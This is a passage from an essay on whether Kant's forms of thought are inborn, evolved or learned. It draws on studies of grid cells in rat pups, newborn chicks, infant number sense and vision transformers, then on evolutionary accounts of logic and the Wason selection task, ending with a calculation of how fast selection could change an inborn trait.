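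The difference may depend partly on what counts as a grid cell. *The abrupt development of adult-like grid cell firing* (Wills, Barry and Cacucci, 2012) describes how the second team recorded 727 cells from the region next to the hippocampus while pups searched a box for drops of milk. Of these, 65 counted as grid cells, the earliest at 19 days. About 5 per cent of the cells, or 36 of the 727, would pass the grid-cell test by chance, so the team used a recording session only if at least one cell in it had passed more than once.

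Pups that had spent longer in the recording box did not have better cells, so they were not simply learning that box. But they may have learned from moving around in the nest before they ever left it. Wills and colleagues point out that pups crawl, turn and dive through a huddle of littermates, pushing towards the warm centre and getting pushed out again.

Later researchers therefore looked at younger pups. *Coherence among Head Direction Cells before Eye Opening in Rat Pups* reports head direction cells at 11 days, three or four days before the eyelids open. In *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) recorded many cells at once to see which fired together. When an adult rat turns in a full circle, the activity of its head direction cells passes through a series of states and returns to the first,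 so the states form a ring. Grid cells repeat their pattern along two directions on the floor, so their states form a torus, a surface that closes on itself in two ways, like that of a doughnut. Guardamagna and colleagues found the ring at 9 days and the torus at 10, before the pups could see, hear or walk. These patterns gradually lined up with landmarks only after the pups began to explore, at 15 or 16 days.

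This is the strongest evidence so far that the brain prepares a form for spatial experience before most of that experience arrives, though it is stronger for position than for direction. Pups' balance organs respond weakly to rotation within a day or two of birth and work almost as they do in adults by day 8. Pups start pivoting on the spot at day 3 and do it most at day 7. So a pup has felt itself turn for nearly a week by the time the ring appears, but it has travelled hardly any distance by day 10, when the torus appears.

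### Rats that grew up in spheres

Another approach is to withhold experience. Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023), in *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, raised ten rats for two to three months inside opaque spheres, which have no corners or upright walls. Nine other rats grew up in opaque cubes and five in large cages full of objects. The researchers then put the rats in a square arena for the first time. They also tested four rats that had grown up normally and then lived in spheres for more than ten weeks as adults. The table shows how many of the recorded cells counted as grid cells in the larger of two arenas.

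| Where the rats lived | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere from birth | 2 of 31 | 0 of 21 | 1 of 32 | 6 of 28 |
| Cube from birth | 4 of 27 | 12 of 54 | 4 of 32 | – |
| Enriched cage from birth | 8 of 53 | 11 of 37 | 9 of 33 | – |
| Sphere as adults only | 8 of 47 | 13 of 53 | 6 of 50 | – |

About one cell in a hundred would pass this test by chance, so the rats raised in spheres showed little sign of a grid for three days. By the seventh day, they had about as many grid cells as the other rats. Growing up in a sphere had no clear effect on head direction cells. Ulsaker-Janke and colleagues suggest that the grid may have been there all along, and that the rats needed a few days to learn to anchor it to a room with walls. The 2026 recordings from younger pups fit that suggestion well.

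Farooq and Dragoi (2024), in *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics*, compared five rats raised in spheres with five raised in ordinary box-shaped cages on their first run along a straight track, at about 24 days old. The researchers could work out a rat's position from the activity of its place cells to within about 5 centimetres, equally well in both groups. But in the rats raised in spheres, similar groups of cells fired at the two ends of the track, as if the track curved back towards its start. Four days of running on straight tracks largely removed the difference.

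Kant thought that Euclid's geometry described the form in which we must perceive anything in space. These rats need no experience of straight lines or flat floors to keep track of their position, but their ability to tell the two ends of a line apart depends partly on that experience.

### Chicks in a world where objects jump

Babies younger than eight or nine months do not search for hidden objects, so the psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they do not yet expect those objects to go on existing. Later researchers measured how long babies looked at surprising events and found signs of this expectation, called object permanence, at three and a half months. By then, babies have watched many things disappear and come back, so they could have learned to expect it.

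Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised eight chicks without that experience. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each spent four days in a chamber where displays showed a single moving object, with nothing ever passing in front of it. Once a chick had imprinted on the object, it watched the object go behind one of two virtual screens and stay there. All eight chicks spent more time beside the correct screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen slid to the middle, covered the object and carried it back to the side. Seven of the eight chicks still chose correctly.

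The researchers then raised eight more chicks, four in a normal world and four in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. The second group saw this happen thousands of times and never saw an object reappear where it had vanished. When tested, all four still went to the screen where the object had disappeared, as did the four from the normal world.

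Simpler rules could produce some or all of these results. A chick that always goes to the place where it last saw its companion would pass the first test and behave as the chicks did in the unnatural world. It would fail the test with the sliding screen, because it last saw the object in the middle. But a chick that follows whatever covered the object would pass all three tests without any belief about where the object is. Whatever rule the chicks used, the results show that they did not learn it by watching objects disappear and did not abandon it when it stopped working.

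This is close to what Boltzmann meant by overshooting. The chicks had the expectation before the relevant experience and kept it through thousands of contrary experiences, even though it was false in their world. An animal able to reflect on such an expectation might well have considered it a necessary truth.

The expectation may still depend on something like experience. Before an animal first sees, bursts of activity spread across its retina in patches that hold together and move along continuous paths. Wood and colleagues suggest that these retinal waves train the developing brain to treat the world as made of lasting objects, and that a critical period then closes and fixes the result. They also report an earlier finding that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop weaker object permanence, so contradictions the chicks see can weaken the expectation, even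 though they can ignore those that happen out of sight.

### How much has to be built in?

Some of the same researchers have tried to find out how much an animal needs at the start by training a machine on the animal's experience. In an older experiment, chicks spent their first week with one virtual object that turned through only 60 degrees. In the second week, they recognised it from eleven new angles. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) built a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber and collected 80,000 images from the viewpoint of an agent moving around in it. They used the images to train vision transformers, which are neural networks that start with no assumptions about how images are laid out in space.

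The networks learned by adjusting their internal summaries of the images. If *s*(*t*, *k*) is how similar the summaries of images *t* and *k* are, then training reduces

*−log { [e^(2s(t, t+1)) + e^(2s(t, t+2))] / Σ e^(2s(t, k)) }*

where the sum covers all the other images in the batch. Suppose there are only four others, two of which come just after image *t*. If all four are equally similar to it, the value is 0.69. If the two that follow have a similarity of 1 and the others 0, it falls to 0.13. The network therefore learns to treat views that follow each other closely as views of the same thing.

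To test a trained network, the researchers added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled examples. Most networks did as well as the chicks or better on the twelfth range of angles when the examples came from the other eleven. The networks still did about as well as the chicks when the examples came from only one range. Untrained networks did worst. Pandey and colleagues conclude that an animal could learn to recognise objects without any inborn knowledge of objects or space.

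That is a good argument against assuming that every early ability needs its own inborn module. But the formula includes the assumption that what is in view now will probably still be in view a moment later. A Kantian could say that the designers put the persistence of objects into the learning rule instead of the knowledge. Recognising an object is also a different task from expecting it to exist while hidden. The networks received their images passively, and agents that had to choose their own movements did less well. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) reports that only some of these agents imprinted on the object in their virtual chamber, though all had the same design and surroundings.

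More recent work models learning before birth. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained networks on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later layers to shapes, and each layer responded to larger parts of the image than the one before. Newborn animals' visual systems have the same organisation. Pandey, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Generic fitting models learn edge representations from prenatal retinal waves*, compare the process to evolution, with variation and selection in a single developing brain. On Campbell's account, this would be another level of blind variation and selective retention.

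Genes build the retina that produces the waves, so the 2026 work on transformers goes too far when it describes the result as structure that develops without any genetic instruction. If waves of a certain shape gave animals better eyesight at birth, selection could favour them, and the species would in effect pass on a way of training the visual system instead of the finished knowledge. The result would still be inborn in the sense that matters here, since the animal would have it before it had seen anything.

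### Quantity and number

The best-known experiment on number in newborn humans is a 2009 study by Véronique Izard and colleagues. Babies a few days old heard sequences of, for instance, four or twelve syllables and then saw pictures of four or twelve objects. They looked longer when the numbers matched if one number was three times the other, but not reliably if it was double. *Number-action coupling across the lifespan*, a 2026 review, describes how this ability sharpens until adolescents can tell ten from eleven at a glance.

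Most of the evidence from chicks concerns a link between number and space. In an experiment published in 2015, Rosa Rugani, Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and a colleague taught three-day-old chicks to find food behind a panel with five dots. The chicks then faced two identical panels, one on each side. They tended to go left when both panels had two dots and right when both had eight. Many people similarly associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right, which researchers had often attributed to reading and schooling.

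Shaki and Fischer (2015), in *Newborn chicks need no number tricks*, replied that the chicks might not be using number. Eight dots usually cover more area than two, have more edge, or lie closer together. Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues (2016), in *Response*, answered that they had checked this in separate experiments, including one that kept the total area of the dots equal. Shaki and Fischer's complaint was that each check removed some of these cues and left others. This complaint is hard to meet because the cues depend on one another. If eight dots have the same total area as two, for example, each dot has to be smaller.

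Another worry was that individual chicks might simply prefer one side. In *Numerical magnitude, rather than individual bias, explains spatial numerical association* (2020), Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues tested chicks with five dots as well as with two and eight, to measure each bird's side preference, and concluded that number still affected which side the chicks chose. Rafael Núñez and Wim Fias had objected that the earlier chick results did not demonstrate a number *line*. Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues replied in *Piece of Evidence* (2016) that they had set out to show an association between number and space, whatever its exact shape.

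Núñez raised a more general objection in 2017, which applies even if every experiment succeeds. He distinguished an approximate sense of quantity, which many animals have, from exact number, which people acquire through language and other symbols. He argued that calling the sense of quantity "number" makes it look as if evolution produced arithmetic, when it produced only some of the abilities that people use to learn it.

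The human evidence supports him. Bonn, Netskou and colleagues (2019), in *The association of brightness with number/duration in human newborns*, played 48 newborns sequences of sounds that grew or shrank in both number and duration. The babies looked longer when the brightness of a picture changed along with the sounds. They may therefore have a general sense of more and less that covers brightness and duration as well as number. Number seems to become more distinct later. Izard, Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene (2008), in *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants*, found that changing the number of objects in a picture activated different regions of three-month-olds' brains than changing the kind of object did.

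Kant's example of a synthetic a priori truth in arithmetic was that seven plus five is twelve. A newborn who cannot reliably tell four from eight cannot tell twelve from eleven either, so it cannot represent what makes the sum correct. Its sense of quantity suggests that humans do not start from nothing, but it is not yet knowledge of arithmetic.

### One object launches another

In the twentieth century, psychologists recreated Hume's billiard-ball example with shapes on a screen. They found that when adults see one shape hit another and the second moves off at once, they immediately have the impression that the first made the second move. The impression disappears if the second shape moves only after a pause of about half a second.

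In 1987 Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble used this difference to test six-month-old babies. One group watched a launch until they were bored, and the other watched a version with a pause. Both groups then saw their film run backwards, which reversed the direction and order of the movements. Reversal also swapped the pusher and the pushed, but only in the launch. The babies who had watched the launch regained more interest than the others. Babies may have seen many collisions by six months, so Elisa Mascalzoni and colleagues later tested newborns, who preferred to look at a launch over similar sequences that adults do not see as causal.

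Mascalzoni and colleagues showed newly hatched chicks, which had never seen anything before, one object striking another and setting it moving. The chicks then preferred to approach the object that had started moving by itself rather than the one it had struck. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people and animals come to see simple shapes as alive, lists several related preferences in chicks without visual experience, including one for objects that change speed. Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023), in *A spontaneous gravity prior*, add a preference for upward movement, which lifeless objects seldom sustain.

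Such preferences do not always replicate. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* describes a later test that failed to reproduce a 2017 finding that inexperienced chicks prefer such objects. Even the preferences that do replicate suggest that chicks are looking for a living companion more than for a cause. Chicks are attracted to the first object in a launch because nothing visible set it in motion. If anything, they begin life by dividing things into those that need a push to move and those that do not, whereas Kant's principle allows no such exceptions.

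The experiments with babies count against Hume's claim that we need repeated experience before we connect two events. But they don't show that the connection is real. Shapes on a screen never push each other, so a viewer who sees a push is mistaken.

### Inborn, selected for and a priori

A trait can be inborn without having been selected for what it now does. *Numbers Driving Space* (Felisatti, Macchinizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal that the link between small numbers and the left comes from a general tendency of vertebrates to attend to their left side, which is controlled by the right half of the brain. On this view, the link would be a by-product, since looking for two things on the left has no obvious benefit for a chick. The link is also not very rigid. In the paper's own experiments with 70 day-old chicks, training with rising or falling sequences of numbers affected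 how the birds later explored.

Other inborn traits look more like adaptations, although rough ones. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* describes chicks that hatched in darkness and then saw moving points of light. They approached points that moved like a walking hen, but also points that moved like a cat. In an ordinary nest, the first large animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother, so selection would have had little opportunity to refine the preference.

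The case for natural selection is strongest for the sense of direction. Many mammals and other vertebrates have cells that respond to their position or direction, and a pup needs to find its way back to the nest as soon as it can leave. Wills and colleagues suggest that the order in which these cells mature may also be an adaptation. Wild rats grow up in a small chamber at the end of a narrow tunnel, where direction and boundaries matter more than open floor, and cells for direction and boundaries develop before grid cells. This is still only a suggestion, but biologists could test it on a related species that raises its young in the open.

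Popular accounts have often skipped the further question of whether any of these traits is a Kantian form. In *Yes We Kant*, Neuroskeptic wrote that the 2010 rat recordings would not have surprised Kant. But Kant rejected ready-made inborn categories, and he claimed much more than these animals show. Under his principle of substance, the total amount of matter in the world never changes. The chicks expected only that an object would stay behind a screen, and even that expectation weakened after about a minute.

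Grid cells come closest to Kant's form of intuition. When Wills and colleagues moved young rats from one box to another, the cells' firing pattern could shift or rotate but kept its internal structure, as it does in adults. The rats were fitting each new place into the same arrangement, roughly as Kant described, rather than copying the pattern from either box.

But he also held that nobody could experience anything as outside themselves without that form. Rat pups can find their way around before the grid pattern becomes fixed relative to the floor. At 16 days, they make short trips away from their littermates and return by a shorter path than they took out, even in the dark.

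## Reasoning and logic: adaptation, by-product or learned skill?

A rat pup needs a sense of position to take a short cut back to its littermates, but it doesn't need to know that one statement follows from two others. Boltzmann thought people inherit rules of inference as well as forms of perception. Selection could have shaped human reasoning directly. Reasoning could also be a by-product of intelligence or language that evolved for other uses, or a skill each generation learns from the last.

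### Logic as a branch of biology

William Cooper tried to derive logic from evolutionary theory. In *The Biology of Logic*, Cooper (2001) suspects other writers of something like "a Ptolemaic blunder". He thinks that treating logic as fixed and asking how animals adapted to it is like Ptolemy's mistake of putting a motionless Earth at the centre of the heavens. In *Radical Reductionism in Logic*, a later chapter of the same book, he describes his position as the view that biology is all there is to logic.

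Miller (2009), in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, describes Cooper's comparison between reasoning and flying. To understand how birds fly, we need aerodynamics as well as an account of how wings evolved. Cooper thinks the evolutionary account is enough for reasoning, because there are no separate laws of logic for the brain to master.

Cooper's derivation starts with a species in which some animals have shells and others don't, and any animal that a predator spots can either dig or run. The combination of body and behaviour that leaves the most offspring on average will take over. In Miller's illustration, a smuggler faces a decision of the same form when choosing between a speedboat and a dinghy, and between bluffing and fleeing. Cooper thinks selection produced minds that make such decisions by weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. The derivation then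 uses the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that anyone with sufficiently orderly preferences chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every event.

Cooper gets logic from probability by defining what it means for a conclusion to follow. It follows from some premises if we can bring it as close to certainty as we like by making the premises certain enough. The rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" passes this test. If each premise has a probability of 0.95, then

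*p(B) ≥ 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90*

and if each has a probability of 0.995, the minimum rises to 0.99.

Miller objects that this is circular. The calculation works because B is true in every case where "A" and "if A then B" are both true, which is the rule Cooper wanted to derive. The usual axioms of probability already contain such relations. Miller also finds no evidence for the step from animals to decision-makers. He thinks sensible people guess which action will turn out best and correct their mistakes, rather than calculate averages.

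*Reducing logic* (2004), a critique of Cooper's book, adds that even a successful derivation would not show that logic evolved, since people might derive logic equally well from models unrelated to evolution. Our ancestors needed to find food and avoid predators, but their brains did not have to work like the evolutionary process that produced them. Finding out whether selection shaped reasoning requires studying how people reason.

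### Four cards

Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, G, 7 and 8. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other" is true? The answer is A and 8, because only a card with an A and a number other than 7 could break the rule. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) reports that only about 10 per cent of people get this right. Most choose A and 7, or just A.

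These answers are less foolish than they look. Suppose the A card has a probability *p* of breaking the rule, the 8 card has a probability *q*, and the two are independent. Someone who turns over only the A is wrong about the rule only if the A card obeys it and the 8 card does not. Their chance of being right is therefore

*1 − q(1 − p)*

or 0.75 if both probabilities are one half.

People do much better with some rules. If the cards represent customers in a bar and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19, most people check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed that selection had given us mental procedures for detecting cheats. Exchanging favours benefits both sides only if people can recognise those who take favours without returning them.

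Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, tested this on Harvard students with unfamiliar rules, so that they could not rely on remembering similar cases. One rule was that any man who ate cassava root had to have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit and men needed a tattoo to get it. In another, the rule only described what people ate, perhaps because men with and without tattoos lived in different places. In the first experiment, 75 per cent of the 24 students chose the right two cards when the rule was a social one. In the second, 25 per cent of another 24 students did so when an unfamiliar rule was only descriptive.

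Cosmides then reversed the social rule to read "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The logically correct choice is now to check the men with tattoos and the men who do not eat cassava root. A person looking for cheats would still check the cassava eaters and the men without tattoos. Cosmides predicted that people would give the second answer, and they did.

If Cosmides is right, selection shaped how people reason without making them logical. She argues that a specialised procedure can be better than logic because it can reach conclusions that are probably true but do not strictly follow from the premises. Such procedures would be laws of thought in Boltzmann's broad sense. The students' answers to the reversed rule could be an example of overshooting.

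Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought that people learn a general scheme for permissions from everyday life, an explanation that doesn't need a procedure for detecting cheats. In their experiment, 61 per cent of people correctly tested an abstract rule that anyone who wants to take action A must first satisfy condition P, compared with 19 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides replied that the comparison was unfair because the permission problem stated its rule twice, in different words.

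Sperber and colleagues explain the results by how people understand sentences. They point out that with letters and numbers, people have to find out whether the rule is true, while in the bar they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. Sperber and colleagues think people draw consequences from a rule in the order they come to mind, stop when they have found enough to make the rule worth stating, and choose the cards that bear on those consequences. "If there is an A, there is a 7" makes people think of As with 7s, while a rule about drinking makes them think of underage drinkers.

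This explains, as cheating cannot, why about 60 per cent of people solve the puzzle if the rule is "if there is an A, there is *not* a 7". The rule makes them think of an A with a 7, the one combination that would break it. Sperber and colleagues predicted that people could succeed with any subject matter if the context drew attention to the possible exception. In one of their experiments, a machine had been printing the wrong letter on some cards, and an engineer who had repaired it said that it now followed the rule. More than half of the participants chose the right cards, although nobody could have cheated.

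Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that when people have a specialised procedure for a problem, it takes over from general comprehension. Sperber and Girotto, in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, answered that finding a cheat in such experiments is hardly reasoning. Anyone who knows that a cheat takes the benefit without meeting the requirement can pick out the two people who might be cheating, just as anyone who knows what a bachelor is can pick out who might be one. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, also showed that the same rule could lead people to either pattern of choices, whether they were testing its truth or looking for violations.

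The card experiments are therefore weak evidence for a specialised adaptation. Cosmides and Tooby (2015), in *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, rely on a wider range of findings. Children can detect cheats at three or four, and people in the Amazon who live by hunting and gardening do it as reliably as adults in market economies, so the ability is unlikely to depend on schooling or modern trade. It could still be learned, however, because every society exchanges favours and every child therefore gets practice.

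### Reasons for other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning is an adaptation for argument. Philosophy Now's *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber* describes the two puzzles they started from. The first is why only humans evolved reasoning if it is so useful. The second is why, if it evolved to improve our decisions, it is "both biased and lazy", so that we quickly find support for what we already think and are slow to check it.

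Nautilus' *The Problem with the Way Scientists Study Reason* compares such questions to testing a cherry pitter as a hammer. The tool hammers nails badly, but it makes sense to anyone who knows what it is for. Mercier and Sperber think people reason to justify themselves, convince others, and evaluate others' arguments. Bias is useful to someone making a case. Laziness does little harm, because a listener will point out a weak argument and the speaker can then find a better one.

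This theory predicts that people should judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. In an experiment published in 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues asked people to solve simple logical problems and explain their answers. They then showed each participant other people's answers and explanations, but one of these was the participant's own, presented as someone else's. Among those who did not notice the switch, more than half rejected their own argument, and they rejected it more often if it was wrong.

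The theory also predicts that people reason better in discussion than alone. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9 per cent of students working alone solved the puzzle with letters and numbers, but 75 per cent of groups did. Some groups solved it even though no member had started with the right answer.

These results show that argument improves reasoning, at least when one person can demonstrate the answer to the others. They are weaker evidence that reasoning evolved for argument, because we would also expect them if people learned to reason by arguing. The theory also does not explain on its own why convincing arguments should be valid, since speakers benefit from any argument that persuades. Selection would favour valid arguments only if listeners could already tell them from invalid ones well enough to avoid being misled.

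### Intelligence and language

Selection may never have favoured reasoning in particular. Cosmides and Tooby quote the biologist H. Allen Orr, who suggested in 2003 that an organism with a big enough brain simply works out which behaviour benefits it. They reply that a big brain explains nothing until someone specifies what it does, and they are right that "general intelligence" is often just a name for the ability it is supposed to explain.

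General ability matters for some problems. In 1998 Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students who solved card problems like Wason's had higher scores on university entrance tests than those who failed. The difference was smaller for rules like the one about beer. So solving abstract problems may depend on a general ability to set aside the first answer that comes to mind, which would be useful well beyond logic.

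Logical reasoning could be a by-product of language. Understanding the word "or" requires seeing that if one of two alternatives is false, the other must be true. If selection favoured language because it helped people to communicate, the ability to draw such inferences might have come with it. However, in 2009 Martin Monti and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged arguments that depended on words such as "if", "or" and "not". These judgements relied mainly on regions outside the classic language areas, whereas judging whether "X gave Y to Z" implies "Z received Y from X" did use the language areas. Adults therefore don't seem to reason just by processing sentences, though language could still have helped them to acquire the ability as children.

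### A skill like reading

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that people learn many distinctively human ways of thinking from one another, much as they learn to read. Reading involves specialised brain areas, and brain damage can destroy it while sparing other abilities, yet writing is far too recent for natural selection to have built those areas for reading. Heyes thinks genes give babies more basic advantages, such as an interest in faces and voices, good memories and powerful general learning. Culture then supplies what she calls gadgets, including language, imitation and the ability to understand other minds.

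Heyes's main cases don't include deduction, but the theory extends to it easily. The theory also weakens an argument by Cosmides and Tooby, who cite evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about social exchange more than other reasoning. If reading can have its own machinery in the brain without being an adaptation, the detection of cheats can too.

*The phylogeny and ontogeny of deductive reasoning* (2012) argues that before people invented logic and mathematics, they might have had only rough precursors of deduction, which improved together with the practices that used them. People need not have been able to reason deductively before inventing logic, just as birds did not need fully formed wings before they could begin to fly.

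Alexander Luria's interviews in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s support this. He told farmers who had never been to school that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and then asked what colour the bears there were. Many would not answer, because they had never been there. People with a little schooling usually said "white".

The farmers had no trouble with inference. Anyone who says "I could only know if I had been there, and I haven't, so I don't know" has reasoned from two premises to a conclusion. But the farmers would not accept a stranger's premises for the sake of argument, which schoolchildren have to practise constantly.

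People also can't learn *all* inference by being told rules, as Lewis Carroll showed in a dialogue published in 1895. A tortoise accepts "A" and "if A then B" but not "B". Achilles asks it to accept a further rule, that if both premises are true then B is true. The tortoise accepts this rule as a third premise but still does not accept B. Adding more rules won't help a pupil who cannot apply any of them, so some ability to infer must come before such teaching.

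### Ruling things out

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus is said to have described a dog that follows its prey to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs the first two, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that its prey took one of the three roads, did not take the first or the second, and so must have taken the third.

Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues looked for this kind of inference in babies of 12 and 19 months (2018). The babies watched films of two different objects with identical-looking tops. Both objects went behind a screen, and a cup scooped one up so that only its top was visible. The other object then came out from behind the screen, so the babies could work out which one was in the cup. They looked longer if the cup turned out to contain the wrong object. Their pupils, like adults', also widened when they could first have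 made the inference, but not in similar scenes that required no inference.

The usual test for animals is simpler. In 2004 Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and showed great apes the empty one. Many then chose the other cup. Some could also use sound, choosing the other cup when Call shook the empty one and it made no noise.

An ape can pass this test by avoiding a cup it has seen to be empty, since there is only one other cup to choose. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey therefore used four cups in a 2016 study of children. They hid one sticker in the first pair of cups and another in the second pair, then showed that one cup in the first pair was empty. The other cup in that pair had to contain a sticker, while each cup in the second pair had an even chance of containing one. A child who only avoided the empty cup would choose the certain one a third of the time. Children aged three to five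 chose it more often, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not. Later studies found that a grey parrot and some baboons could pass similar tests.

Even this may not require the concepts of "or" and "not". In 2009 the philosopher Michael Rescorla suggested that Chrysippus's dog might use something like a map with a probability attached to each place. A child who starts with a probability of 0.5 for each cup and lowers one to 0 only has to raise the other to 1. The babies might have done something similar by matching two remembered objects to two places, so that when one object turned up, only one match was left. These systems give the logically correct answer, but they apply only to mutually exclusive options in a known set of places. Someone with a general concept of "or" can also reason that a law is either unjust or badly written.

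### How could selection make us right about logic?

Schechter (2018), in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, explains a puzzle about logical knowledge. When people think carefully, their beliefs about what is logically true are mostly correct. Schechter compares this to a coin that lands heads on exactly the prime-numbered flips out of a thousand, which nobody would put down to luck. But if logical truths don't depend on us and have no causal effects, it is hard to see why our beliefs should match them. We can't see or hear logical truths, and they can't harm people who deny them.

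Schechter argues in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* that our ancestors only had to reason well about ordinary things, not detect logical truths, and that logical beliefs come from the same rules of reasoning. For example, if we suppose that A is true and that if A then B, we can infer B. We can then drop the suppositions and conclude that if A is true, and if A then B, then B is true, which is a logical truth.

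Schechter then has to explain why valid reasoning is useful, since a valid conclusion contains no information beyond what is in the premises. He imagines someone looking for a glass of water who believes that it is either here or over there, and that it is not here. Until this person puts the two beliefs together, they have no reason to walk over there. Deduction turns information into a form that can guide action. Schechter thinks it was especially useful for long-term planning, where people must combine many facts, they have time to think, and a mistake may do serious harm.

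Natural selection could favour valid inference even if logical truths cause nothing. In an invented example, a predator is always in one of two groves, and an animal has to rest in one of them. When the animal looks into the first grove and sees no predator, it is right 90 per cent of the time. If it infers that the predator is in the second grove and rests in the first, it is safe 90 per cent of the time. An animal that chooses at random is safe 50 per cent of the time, and one that draws the opposite conclusion is safe only 10 per cent of the time.

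Logical laws have no causal effect on an animal's survival, which depends on where the predator is and where the animal's brain makes it go. But a valid inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so the disposition to make it is useful wherever the premises are usually right. Similarly, the number 23 has no causal effects, but someone who sees that 23 fruits can't be shared equally among four people without cutting one saves time.

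Natural selection could not have favored our ancestors for reasoning correctly about algebraic geometry, or about worlds very different from ours. Schechter therefore treats the generality of our logical rules as a side effect, since a rule that works for every subject is simpler than one that works only for predators and food. He makes a similar point about concepts. An animal could have a separate concept for each useful pair of alternatives, such as "blue-or-green", but with only 100 basic features it would need 4,950 of these, and the single concept "or" could replace them all. On this account, our reliability about logic is "a byproduct of a byproduct".

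Dan Baras thinks we need only explain why we hold our logical beliefs. Because logical truths could not have been false, that explanation already implies that the beliefs are true. Schechter disagrees. Suppose a student copied down random digits in an arithmetic test and got every sum right. We could explain why the student wrote each digit without explaining why all the answers were correct, even though the sums could not have had different answers.

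Schechter's argument from simplicity is more doubtful. Cosmides's procedure for detecting cheats is narrow without needing a list of exceptions, because it is built from concepts such as benefit and cost. A general rule is simpler only if it replaces many narrow ones, so the argument requires that our ancestors needed to reason about many different things. This is plausible, and resembles the argument that eyes which serve many needs should be accurate.

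Simple rules can also be invalid. "If A then B; B; so A" is as short as the valid rule "If A then B; A; so B", and people use it all the time. It is often useful, since someone who sees wet ground in the morning is usually right to think that it rained. Plans also don't need inferences that can never fail, because the premises are uncertain anyway. If a hunter's information is right nine times in ten, a rule that fails once in a thousand uses will hardly affect the hunter's catch.

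Schechter distinguishes fast heuristics from a slower system for careful reasoning, and he could assign the inference about rain to the heuristics. That would explain how people can make a mistake and later recognise it. But people often recognise it only after someone offers a counterexample, such as that a neighbour watered the lawn.

Schechter claimed only to show that an evolutionary explanation is possible. In 2018 he suspected that natural selection accounts for a core of our deductive ability and social influences for the rest. The evidence fits this division better than it fits selection or culture alone, although nobody has shown where the core ends. If the core contains only the reasoning by elimination that children need to find a sticker hidden among four cups, then most of what logicians call the laws of thought is too recent to have evolved by natural selection.

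## Could the categories change?

If people learned most of logic from one another within the last few thousand years, human thinking can change much faster than human genes. The claim that our forms of thought could change can therefore mean three things. A genetic change would give later generations different inborn forms. A scientific change replaces the principles on which physicists build their theories. A cultural change gives people new ways, such as counting, to use the minds they were born with.

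Changes in our theories are easy to confuse with changes in our genes. Explaining Boltzmann's philosophy in *On the objective existence of physical processes*, Sanchez-Guillen and Vázquez (2009) write that our representations of the world may evolve as experiments require and "of course by our own evolution". But an experiment can overturn a theory within a few years without changing anyone's genes. Ribeiro and Videira mean a genetic change when they say that Kant's categories will change. Erdmann seems to have meant this too when he told Husserl that people might someday need a different logic.

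Kant could have accepted a genetic change in the categories. In *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1965, first published in 1920), the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach points out that Kant never denied that other beings might have different forms of thought. Kant's theory allows that our species could slowly turn into such beings. It rules out only that *experience* could change the forms, since all experience depends on them. The history of physics is therefore a more direct test of Kant's theory than human evolution is.

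### How fast could genes change a form of thought?

Natural selection can change an inborn form of thought only if people inherit differences in that form, and if those differences affect how many children they have. Suppose that both conditions hold. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that people reproduce asexually, so every child has exactly its parent's version, and that people with a new version have 1 per cent more children than the rest. The ratio of people with the new version to people without it then grows by 1 per cent in each generation. If they start as 1 per cent of the population, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99 before they make up 99 per cent:

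*(1/99) × 1.01ⁿ = 99*

*n = ln(99 × 99) / ln 1.01 ≈ 924*

At 25 years to a generation, this takes about 23,000 years. The time depends heavily on the size of the advantage.

| Advantage | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 230,000 |
| 1% | 924 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 97 | 2,400 |

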